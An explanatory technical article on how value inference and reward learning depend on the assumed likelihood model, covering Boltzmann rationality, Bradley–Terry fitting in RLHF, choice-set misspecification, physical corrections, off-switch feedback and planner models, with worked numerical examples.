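# Choosing the likelihood model that links human behavior to the values an AI infers

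## What a likelihood does in value inference

Value inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they do or say. AI designers turned to it because they find it very hard to write down a goal that a machine can pursue without unwanted results, so they let the machine estimate the goal by observing people. When the evidence is behavior in a task, this is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) relates IRL to the study of revealed preferences in economics and psychology, which mostly deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with long sequences of them.

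Every estimate of a person's values from their behavior relies on a likelihood, which is an assumed probability for each thing the person might do, given their values. It is also called the human model or the behavioral model. The values usually take the form of a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes or actions. Inference uses the likelihood to work backward from behavior to values, so a mistake in the likelihood can lead to a mistake about what the person wants.

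Chatbot training also depends on a likelihood model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two answers and developers fit a reward function to their picks. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that how rewards relate to choices "fundamentally shapes what can be learned".

### Why behavior needs a linking rule

A person in muddy shoes crosses a living room to the front door, walking around a pale rug that lies on the direct path. Most observers would conclude that the person wants to keep the rug clean, because they assume that the person saw the rug, could have crossed it, and tends to act in line with their own wishes. Without those assumptions, the detour is consistent with any values. Someone who wanted to ruin the rug but always acted against their own wishes would take the same path, and so would someone who cared about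 nothing and walked around it out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this point. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes the person's skills and biases. They proved that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof is trivial because a planner can produce the observed behavior regardless of the reward function. The probability of a behavior given a reward function therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how probable each planner is.

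Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out perverse ones. A planner that ignores its reward takes hardly more code to describe than the behavior itself, and reversing the sign of both planner and reward turns a sensible account into its opposite while adding almost nothing to its length. This part of their case is only semi-formal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could favor the sensible account. The one-line proof does not have this limitation. People routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. A machine needs some such assumption too, and its designer has to supply it.

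### Bayes' rule for rewards

To do calculations on the living room example, we can write it as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard way to describe a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. The states are the floor squares where the person can stand, and the actions are steps in four directions. The transition probabilities give the chance that a step leads to a particular square. For the intended square, this chance is close to one on a dry floor and lower on a slippery one. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, but we can ignore it for a walk this short. A trajectory is the sequence of squares and steps in one complete walk from start to door.

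Suppose the reward function gives ten points for reaching the door and subtracts half a point for each step and one point for each rug square. The detour (A) takes six steps and touches no rug, so it earns 7. The direct walk (B) takes four steps and crosses two rug squares, so it earns 6. For a person who does not mind a dirty rug, the rug penalty is zero and B earns 8. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a similar grid with three unknown weights, one each for staying off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal.

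With a likelihood in hand, Bayes' rule turns a walk into a belief about rewards:

P(r | behavior) = P(behavior | r) × P(r) / P(behavior)

P(r) is the prior, the belief in reward function r before the observation. The denominator is the same for every r and only makes the beliefs add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for keeping a probability for every candidate because a typical problem has too little information to identify a single one. In their small example with four states, the same behavior makes sense with the high reward in any of three states.

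Their likelihood covers one action at a time. The probability of action a in state s rises exponentially with Q*(s, a), the expected total discounted reward from taking a and acting optimally afterward. They also assume that the person follows a fixed policy, a rule for acting that does not change over time, so they can multiply the probabilities of separate actions. That is a substantial assumption for someone still learning a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on uncertain and error-prone people also assumed a fixed policy.

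*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still applies the same rule. It leaves the transition probabilities out of the likelihood because they appear in both the numerator and denominator and cancel. The dynamics of the task affect the likelihood only through the value of each action.

Computing a belief over all reward functions is often infeasible, so many systems use maximum-likelihood fitting instead. They search for the single reward function that makes the observed behavior most probable, without using a prior. The likelihood plays the same role in both procedures, but maximum-likelihood fitting gives no measure of uncertainty about the reward function it returns.

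### The Boltzmann rule and its origins

Most of the field fills in the likelihood with one formula. Let C be the choice set, the options from which the person is assumed to have chosen, and let r(c) be the reward of the trajectory that option c stands for. A Boltzmann-rational person picks c with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow value, from random choice at zero to error-free choice at infinity. With two options the formula shrinks to

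P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)]))

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on rating chess players in 1928; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

RLHF developers usually fit this two-option version by maximum likelihood. For each pair of answers, they subtract the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's reward and adjust the reward function to reduce the loss, −log P(preferred over rejected). At β = 1, the loss is 0.313 for a gap of +1 and 1.313 for a gap of −1, so the fit moves toward rewards that rank the answers as the annotators did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as the binary logit model that economists have long estimated. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls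 it logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading it as a theory of human values. Fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement also affect the labels. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can reproduce all three majorities.

One justification for the Boltzmann rule comes from an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 about choice from sets of different sizes. Under the axiom, the chance of picking an option from a small set equals its chance in the full set, divided by the combined chance, also in the full set, of everything in the small set. The axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive weight and people choose in proportion to the weights. Writing the weight as exp(β r(c)) gives the Boltzmann rule.

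The axiom also has a drawback, which the economist Daniel McFadden illustrated with a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people split evenly between the two, and then a second bicycle is added that differs only in color. Intuitively, half of them should still take the pony. Under Luce's axiom, the odds between the pony and the first bicycle cannot change, so each option gets a third. McFadden (1976) concluded in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that no formula that uses only average values and ignores how similar the options are can avoid this kind of problem.

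Economists derived the same formula from a random utility model, in which each option's utility is the sum of a part the analyst can predict and a part the analyst cannot observe, and the person always chooses the option with the highest total. If the unobserved parts are independent draws from one extreme-value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form, and β is inversely proportional to the spread of the unobserved part. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists such as Luce treat choice itself as random, whereas McFadden treats the person as choosing deterministically and the analyst as lacking information.

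Suppose the person sometimes crosses the rug. One analyst treats this as an error, while another suspects a reason that the model leaves out, such as being late for a train. The difference hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters a good deal for inferring values. If the second analyst is right, a machine built on the first view would "correct" a choice that the person had good reason to make.

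A model can predict behavior accurately and still be partly wrong about what people value, as McFadden's best-known test shows. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 percent, and in 1975 the actual share was 6.2 percent. Yet in ACCESS Magazine McFadden admits to having been partly "right for the wrong reasons", since the team had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and their use of buses. Errors about what travelers cared about matter for value inference because its goal is to learn what people value.

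### The formula as a model of near-best choice

Jeon and colleagues offer a justification that needs neither Luce's axiom nor unseen utilities. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and attention satisfice: they accept an option that is good enough. Suppose all one knows is that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions p over the options have that average. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the most spread-out of them, on the ground that any other would smuggle in information one does not have. Finding it means maximizing

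−Σ p(c) log p(c) + β [Σ p(c) r(c) − (max r − ε)] + λ [Σ p(c) − 1]

The first term is the entropy. The brackets enforce the average shortfall and the requirement that probabilities add up to one, and β and λ are the multipliers that go with them. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives

−log p(c) − 1 + β r(c) + λ = 0

so p(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)), and dividing by the total yields the Boltzmann rule. The rationality coefficient thus acquires a meaning: each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, and smaller shortfalls go with larger values. For two options one point apart, β = 1 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.269, the probability of picking the worse option times the point it costs.

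This argument is about what to assume in near-total ignorance, so it is weaker than evidence about people. The Boltzmann rule also matches Simon's idea only loosely. Someone who accepts only options above a threshold would never pick a terrible one, whereas the Boltzmann rule gives every option some chance. Analysts are also seldom so ignorant. Psychologists have documented many systematic departures from rational choice, and once an analyst knows of one, maximum entropy no longer favors a distribution that leaves it out. Skalse and Abate therefore expect the standard IRL likelihoods, including the Boltzmann rule, to be wrong in most situations.

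### One detour, two conclusions

The living room is enough to show what the likelihood contributes. Consider two hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.5. If the rug matters to the person, the detour A earns 7 and the direct walk B earns 6, a gap of +1. If it does not, A still earns 7 but B earns 8, a gap of −1. Set β = 1. The Boltzmann rule then gives the detour a probability of 0.731 under the first hypothesis and 0.269 under the second. The person takes the detour, and Bayes' rule gives

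P(rug matters | A) = (0.731 × 0.5) / (0.731 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.5) = 0.731

Now suppose a sofa normally blocks the direct way, and the person didn't notice that someone moved it this morning. Because the person doesn't know B is available, the choice set contains only A. A then has probability 1 under either hypothesis, and belief stays at 0.5. Only the assumed options have changed, since the walk and the values under consideration are the same as before.

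More observations do not correct the mistake. If an analyst wrongly includes B, each new detour multiplies the odds that the rug matters by about 2.7, and after five detours the analyst puts the probability at 0.993. But a person who didn't know about the direct route would take the detour all five times, whatever they thought of the rug.

### Kinds of evidence and the decisions they force

Five kinds of evidence call for a likelihood.

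- In a demonstration, a person performs the task, and the choice set is usually every trajectory the person could have produced.
- In a comparison, a person sees two trajectories or two written answers and picks one, so the options are at least in plain view.
- A correction is an intervention in something the machine is already doing, as when a person pushes a robot's arm away from a table edge. The push has no reward of its own, so the designer needs a grounding, a rule that translates a piece of feedback into the trajectories it stands for.
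- Stated preferences are what people say they want, in an instruction, a survey or a conversation. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) lists the familiar difficulties: people may not report honestly, and the phrasing of a question can sway the answer.
- Everyday choices are ordinary conduct that nobody intended as a message to a machine. A commuter takes the train, or someone lines up the shoes by the door.

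Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula can cover many kinds of such evidence, provided someone specifies the choice set and the grounding each time. Both require judgments about people that can't be derived from the mathematics.

A designer must specify which options the person knew of and could take, how far ahead the person plans, and what the person believes about the consequences. A judge who compares two clips of a robot may be adding up what happened in each or rating the decisions behind it, and the designer has to choose between these readings. When people state their values in words, the designer must decide which outcomes the words refer to and when to trust them over conflicting behavior. The likelihood must also include how much people err and in what patterns. Finally, it has to account for differences between people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions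 that when developers pool comparisons from many evaluators, they get a single score that depends on whom they sampled and how they combined the answers, not a neutral human preference.

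## Specifying the options a person chose from

Jeon and colleagues build a likelihood for a new kind of evidence by specifying the choice set and then grounding each option in a trajectory. The table below applies these two steps to five kinds of evidence.

Some acts fit many trajectories. The instruction "avoid the rug", for example, fits every path that stays off the rug. A grounding may therefore return a probability distribution over trajectories, and the average reward under that distribution then replaces r(c). Jeon and colleagues treat instructions and hand-written reward functions this way. For the other kinds of feedback in the table, each option stands for one trajectory.

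| Evidence | Choice set | Grounding | Likelihood of the observed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: path 1 over path 2 | The two paths on show | Each path stands for itself | exp(β r(1)) / [exp(β r(1)) + exp(β r(2))] |
| Demonstration d | Every path the person could have produced | Each path stands for itself | exp(β r(d)) / Σ exp(β r(d′)), summed over every path d′ |
| Correction by push u | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent by the push | exp(β r(plan bent by u)) / Σ exp(β r(plan bent by u′)), summed over every push u′ |
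| Switching off | Off, or do nothing | Off: the plan up to that moment, then standing still. Nothing: the whole plan | exp(β r(halt)) / [exp(β r(halt)) + exp(β r(plan))] |
| Reward (+1) rather than punishment (−1) | +1 or −1 | +1: the path the robot took. −1: the path the person expected | exp(β r(taken)) / [exp(β r(taken)) + exp(β r(expected))] |

In the last row, Jeon and colleagues interpret +1 and −1 relative to what the person expected, rather than more simply as the reward itself, because experiments have found that people praise and scold this way. For example, a robot that spills a little coffee may please someone who expected a bigger spill but annoy someone who expected none. Designers usually have no record of the path the person expected, so they have to guess it.

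A person demonstrating a task can search through far more paths than a screen could show, and the system benefits from that search. But nobody observes which paths the person considered, and a wrong guess about them can lead the system to infer the wrong values.

The rejected options determine what we can infer from a choice. When β is very large, each likelihood reduces to a set of inequalities requiring the chosen trajectory to score at least as high as every alternative. In Jeon and colleagues' version of the rug grid, a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal rules out rewards that favor walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration does give information about the goal, because some of the alternatives never reach it. A correction changes the middle of a path but not its ends, so it gives information only about the rug.

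The recipe also covers evidence that people leave unintentionally. If a carpet lies between a door and a paved path and shows no footprints, the people in the house have probably been avoiding it. Here the choice set contains the states the room could have been in, and the grounding maps each state to all the past human trajectories that end in it, weighted equally. The method that inspired this example adds up the probabilities of those trajectories, whereas Jeon and colleagues average the trajectories' rewards inside the exponential. The two calculations generally give different answers, so choosing between them is also a modeling decision.

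To combine several kinds of evidence, one multiplies their likelihoods, each with its own β. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward.

### From a push to a path

Suppose a robot arm is following a planned path and someone pushes it. The push shifts the arm at one moment t by an amount Δq, and the choice set contains every shift the person could have made at that moment. A single shifted point is not a path, so the grounding fills in the rest. It selects the path ξ closest to the plan ξ_R that keeps the same start and end and passes through the shifted point:

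minimize ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²_A subject to ξ(0) = ξ_R(0), ξ(T) = ξ_R(T), ξ(t) = ξ_R(t) + Δq

The matrix A defines what "closest" means. With ordinary distance, the solution would move only one point and leave a spike. Jeon and colleagues suggest building A from the differences between neighboring points, so that an abrupt change counts as a larger distance than a gradual one and the push spreads smoothly in both directions.

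In a small example, a robot plans to carry a cup 40 centimeters above a table at each of five points, and someone pushes the arm down by 10 centimeters at the third. Spreading the push to the neighboring points gives heights of 40, 35, 30, 35 and 40, which lowers the total from 200 to 180. Two hypotheses have equal priors. Under the first, the person wants the cup low, and each centimeter of total height lowers the reward by 0.1. Under the second, the person does not care about height. The first hypothesis gives the bent path a reward 2 higher than the original plan. The table shows the result for four choice sets, with β = 1.

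| Assumed options | P(push), wants it low | P(push), does not care | Belief that the person wants it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bent path and the original | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.638 |
| No push, 10 cm down, 10 cm up | 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.722 |
| The same, plus 20 cm down | 0.117 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| The same four, with a cost for effort | 0.570 | 0.210 | 0.731 |

In the first row, the push counts as an improvement, which means only that the person's path is better than the robot's. Jeon and colleagues point out that this amounts to an ordinary comparison between two paths. In the second row, the push counts as a correction, which the person chose from a set of possible pushes. The same push then provides more evidence, because the person could have pushed up and did not.

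That extra evidence depends on specifying the other possible pushes correctly. The third row adds a deeper push, which would have scored even better if the person wanted the cup low. Because the person stopped at 10 centimeters, the model now counts the downward push as evidence against caring about height. But pushing a robot arm takes effort, and a person may stop when the result is good enough. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the square of the push. In the fourth row, a push of 10 centimeters loses 1 point and a push of 20 loses 4, so the model again counts the downward push as evidence that the person wants the cup low.

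A designer who has no good model of the available pushes can use the improvement reading instead. It requires less from the data but loses the information that the rejected pushes would have provided. It still assumes that the person intended the bent path, but someone pushing in a hurry may not have had a particular path in mind.

Older controllers treated a push as a disturbance, or adjusted the robot's current path without learning anything for next time. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) compares adjusting the path alone with also learning from the adjusted path. In one example, a person wants the robot to carry coffee closer to the table and pushes the robot exactly in line with that preference. The robot that learned from the pushes needed fewer of them to reach the desired path.

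### The unchosen option when someone switches a machine off

Pressing a robot's off button has no direction or size, but it becomes informative once the designer specifies what the person would otherwise have done. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the alternative is doing nothing, which corresponds to the robot completing its whole plan. Pressing the button corresponds to the robot following the plan up to that moment, then standing still until the time runs out. The two trajectories are identical before the press, so when rewards add up over time, only the difference afterward matters.

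Suppose the rest of the plan would deliver a parcel, worth 5 points, and knock over a vase on the way. If the person loses 8 points when the vase breaks, finishing the plan is worth −3 and standing still is worth 0. At β = 1, the person presses the button with probability 0.953. If the vase is worthless to them, the probability is 0.007. A single press raises the system's probability that the vase matters from 0.5 to 0.993, and the system can apply what it learned to other plans that endanger the vase.

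By the same arithmetic, letting the robot carry on lowers the belief from 0.5 to about 0.05. This update is correct only if the person was watching and could reach the button. Someone on the phone in the next room had only one option, so the fact that they didn't press the button is no evidence of what they value. A system that treats every uninterrupted minute as approval will become confident about the values of people who weren't watching.

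The grounding has two weaknesses. First, it compares standing still with what the robot was actually going to do, but the person reacts to what they think it was going to do. If they stop the robot because they expect it to hit the vase, when its plan in fact curved around it, the model may infer that they did not want the parcel. Second, the grounding assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is, which is not true of a drone that loses power. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the same two options and a halted trajectory, so both weaknesses apply to current work.

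When a person can give a demonstration, correct the robot or switch it off, the kind of feedback they pick is itself a choice. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen not to give the robot arm a gentle push, perhaps because no small change would have fixed its plan. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it with a second Boltzmann rule, in which the options are the kinds of feedback. As with other choices, the inference holds only if the person knew that the arm would respond to a push.

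### Corrections that fit no available reward

All these likelihoods assume that the system can represent the true reward. In robotics, the reward is typically a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a path, such as its distance from a laptop. If a person cares about something the features don't capture, all the rewards the system can represent are wrong, but Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them.

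Bobu and colleagues show how this goes wrong with a robot that carries a cup. The robot has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but none for its tilt. When someone twists the cup upright, its height also changes a little, so a system with a fixed β infers a preference about height. The person then has to undo that change, the system infers another preference from the correction, and the arm starts to oscillate.

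Bobu and colleagues address this by estimating β along with the reward. A high β fits well if some available reward explains the input, but if none does, the input looks like noise under all of them and a low β fits best. At β = 0, every reward gives the input the same probability, so the input doesn't change the belief. Doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so they fix the length of the weight vector to give β a meaning.

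Updating a joint belief over weights and β is too slow while an arm is moving, so for corrections they use a shortcut. After a push u, the system computes u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the known features. It then estimates

β = k / [2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the price of effort. A push straight down is close to the cheapest way to lower the cup, so the estimate is high. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup is an expensive way to do it, so the estimate is low, and the person was probably after something else. From recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, Bobu and colleagues learned how to turn this estimate into a probability p that the push concerns a known feature. The update is then

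new weights = old weights − α p × (features of the bent path − features of the plan)

Here the weights express costs, so a feature that the push reduces gets a higher weight. The step size is α. With p = 1 this is the ordinary update, and with p = 0 the push does not change the weights.

They tested the method with 12 people who corrected a real robot arm. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its final paths were closer to the desired ones in their features than under a fixed β (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ detectably. Participants also reported less unwanted learning. They did not report that the robot completed the task better or understood them better, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction has not done what the person wanted, so the cup still tilts.

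A low β is also ambiguous. In one test, people demonstrated how to lower a cup toward the table, and most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the best-scoring path lowered the cup at once and kept it low. Reasonable demonstrations therefore looked clumsy, and a single one did not clearly identify the right reward, although all 12 together did. Confident mistakes are more worrying. The robot had a feature for a laptop but none for the person's body. People who wanted the cup kept away from their body sometimes also kept it away from the laptop, and the system then inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

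### Asking people about the gap

Two methods from 2026 go back to the person when the evidence is unclear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, deal with a feature that varies a lot from one demonstration to the next. The person may not care about it, or may care and have been busy with something else. Their likelihood gives every feature i its own rationality coefficient:

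P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

where θᵢ is the weight on the feature and φᵢ is its value. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probabilities, so no number of demonstrations of this kind can separate indifference (θᵢ near zero) from inattention (βᵢ near zero).

Their system compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where a demonstrator does or does not attend to it. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about, for instance with the sentence "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations, which people give by moving its arm. For these new demonstrations, the likelihood assigns a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others.

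When twelve people tried this on a real arm, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or first acted out what it had learned (−0.016). The gain depended on both the explanation and the new weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse (−0.017), and when the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. An explanation still gives the designer a reason to use the weighting, because it tells people what to focus on. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test how well the system finds it.

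Merker and colleagues start from a fixed list of features, so their question cannot reveal a concern missing from it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people change the list by typing a correction. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" a language model can add distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden it to electronics in general, and remove an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations with the usual Boltzmann rule. In seven simulated grid tasks, this system, called FLEX, scored between 0.91 and 1.00 of the possible reward, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. In a 12-person study, participants rated FLEX higher than that method for understanding what they meant.

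This addresses the missing feature more directly than a low β does, but it leaves part of the likelihood implicit. In principle the system should compute how probable each sentence is given each list of features the person might have in mind, but in practice the language model proposes a new list and nobody computes those probabilities. The paper acknowledges that the model's common sense handles widely shared preferences and fails on personal or unusual ones. FLEX also doesn't use "stay even further away" to infer how much distance matters. And the researchers assigned participants the preferences they conveyed, so the study cannot show how FLEX handles people's own unusual preferences.

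### What happens when the assumed options are wrong

A wrong choice set can mislead a system even when the right reward is available to it, whereas a missing feature means that the system lacks the right reward. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping and overlooks a cheaper, larger packet nearby because its wrapping is dull. A system that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer a preference for flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

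Freedman and colleagues classify mistakes in the assumed set of options by whether the set leaves out real options, adds imaginary ones, or both, and by whether the person could actually take the best option that appears in either the real or the assumed set. They end up with five classes after setting aside cases where the person does something outside the assumed set, because the system can detect those cases and switch to a safe default.

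To measure the damage, they simulated people walking through four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The unknown reward had weights for lava and for each step taken. For each class, they randomly drew six pairs of real and assumed sets per grid. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in the real set, and the system inferred a reward once with the real set and once with the assumed one. The table reports the added performance loss, which is the true reward lost by using the assumed set instead of the real one, so a negative number means the mistake helped.

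| Class | The assumed set | Could the person take the best option? | Mean added loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Adds imaginary options | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Adds imaginary options, including the best | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Does both, and the best is imaginary | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

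The median added loss was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not shift the inferred reward enough to change what the robot did. The average loss was also close to zero when the person could take the best option. The large losses occurred when the system assumed the person had a better option than they did. The average for B3 comes largely from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

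The disasters occur when the assumed set includes better options the person didn't have and omits the worse ones they rejected. Suppose a person has only two routes, both long and both through lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the assumed set contains both routes along with some good ones, the system has evidence that the person avoided a worse route. If the set omits the worse route but keeps the good ones, the chosen route is the longest and has the most lava, so the system infers that the person likes long walks and lava, although they dislike both.

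The tiny averages for A1 and A2 are equal and opposite, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. For any pair of sets from which the person would choose the same option, swapping the real set and the assumed one reverses the sign of the added loss. If both orders are equally likely, the losses cancel to an average of zero. This result is only weakly reassuring because it averages over mistakes in both directions, and designers tend to err in one. They find it easier to list everything that is physically possible than to find out what a person noticed.

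A realistic bias can increase loss even when the system's set of options includes only one path the person didn't consider. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, as people might when they hear the word "goal." The system's set also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person demonstrated the best route they had considered, a long one through lava, and the mismatch added 0.666 to the loss.

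Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward assuming a large set of options, since that makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the disastrous class B3 less likely. But a larger set also makes B2 more likely, and B2 was the second most harmful class in their results.

### The case for assuming fewer options

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider people who steer an assistive robot arm with a joystick and cannot make it do everything they want. Someone tries to show the arm how to carry coffee upright, but their best attempt spills three quarters of it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning compares that attempt with every movement the arm can make, most of which spill less, and infers that the person wanted to spill.

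Jonnavittula and Losey compare the worst cases of assuming too many options and too few. They assume that the person always picks the best available option, so the system rules out any reward under which the demonstration isn't optimal. Adding options can then only rule out more rewards. If the added options include something better than the person could do, the system may discard the true reward and become fully confident in a false one. If it assumes too few options, the worst case is a set containing only the demonstration, where every reward explains it equally well and the system learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prefer this to certainty about a false reward.

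The proof assumes error-free choice. With a finite β, a smaller set can also produce too much confidence, and Freedman and colleagues found that it did on average in class A1. In the pushing example, removing the 20-centimeter push moved the belief from 0.319 to 0.722, which is further from an even split.

Collecting a small set of options by waiting for people to reveal the limits of their ability takes too long, because they are trying to do well. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt a mug or flip it over, and β is 5, then 50 demonstrations have at most a 29 percent chance of including a flip. They therefore generate alternatives to each demonstration by computing what would have happened with small random errors, with fewer joystick commands, or with steadier ones. Most of these variants spill more coffee than the person did, so the comparison suggests that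 the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

Ten students taught a real robot arm three tasks that the controls did not let them perform properly. The method estimated their reward weights more accurately, and with less performance loss, than a system that assumed they could do anything. It also beat a system that used only the random errors. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* extends the idea by training a neural network, without a list of features, to score each demonstration or correction above slightly altered versions of it.

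Comparing a demonstration only with sloppier versions of it assumes that the demonstration was the best the person could do. If a skilled user deliberately tilts a cup slightly to let it drain, the cup will still be more upright than in the clumsy variants, so the system will infer that the user wanted it upright and "correct" the tilt. The method suits people whose controls limit what they can do, but a larger set is a better guess at the options open to an expert with full control.

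The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the size of the option set is a poor predictor of how much harm it does. In both papers, the harm comes mainly from assuming that people had attractive options they did not have. Leaving out poor options that they did have makes the harm much worse, because those options are evidence that the person was trying. A designer can address both problems by applying a stricter test to options better than what the person did than to options that are worse.

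### Checks for a proposed choice set

Most of these checks need only the data already in hand, and a few require a short conversation with the people who produced it.

- Look for observed choices that fall outside the set. Each one proves the set wrong, and the system needs a safe default for such moments.
- List the options that beat the observed choice under the rewards the designer considers plausible. For each, find evidence that the person knew of it and could have carried it out. In a shop this may mean checking what was in view, and with a robot arm it may mean asking the person to try.
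- Find out where the observed choice ranks. If it comes near the bottom under every plausible reward, a missing or imaginary option is a likelier explanation than strange values.
- Add and remove doubtful options and run the inference again. If the conclusion flips, as it did when the 20-centimeter push came in, the data do not support it without further evidence about the options.
- Wherever silence counts as a choice, confirm that the person was present, paying attention and able to intervene.
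- Test the grounding separately. Show people the bent path that the system derived from their push, or the plan that they interrupted, and ask whether that is what they had in mind.
- Check that the arithmetic covers the set it claims to cover. Nobody can add up every path an arm could take, so Bobu and colleagues used a sample of 1,500 for their demonstrations and admit that they cannot justify the sampling in theory. A second sample, drawn differently, should give a similar answer. Near-duplicate options need attention here too, because the Boltzmann rule counts each copy separately.
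- When the fitted β is low for every available reward, look for a missing feature before blaming the person. When it is high, vary the scene so that features that usually move together come apart, for example by moving the laptop away from the person's body.

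## Choosing a model of how demonstrators plan

A demonstration usually takes many steps, and the best action at one step depends on what the person will do at later ones. The likelihood therefore has to specify the planner that turns a reward function into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three planners as standard in IRL. Two of them use Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward:

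Q*(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. An optimal planner takes only actions with the highest Q*. A Boltzmann-rational planner takes better actions more often:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

The maximum causal entropy planner maximizes expected reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for being unpredictable at each step. This changes the values as well as the choice rule:

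P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α)

Q_soft(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′) / α)]

The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum, and 1/α plays the role of β.

The Boltzmann-rational planner oddly assumes that people make errors at every step but plan as if they would never make another. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use a version in which people foresee their own errors, so they value the next state at the average value of its options, weighted by the chance of choosing each. Chan and colleagues also call this version Boltzmann-rational, so a designer has to check which version a paper means.

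The planners behave differently when choosing between trains in an example adapted from Skalse and Abate. A direct train is worth 5 points. A route with a connection is worth 6 if the traveler gets off at the right station and 4 if they miss it. In the table, β and α are both 1 and there is no discounting. In the last column, a traveler on the direct train also chooses between two equally good seats.

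| Planner | Value of the connecting route | Chance of choosing it | Chance with a choice of seats on the direct train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 6 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Boltzmann-rational, foreseeing errors | 5.762 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 6.127 | 0.755 | 0.607 |

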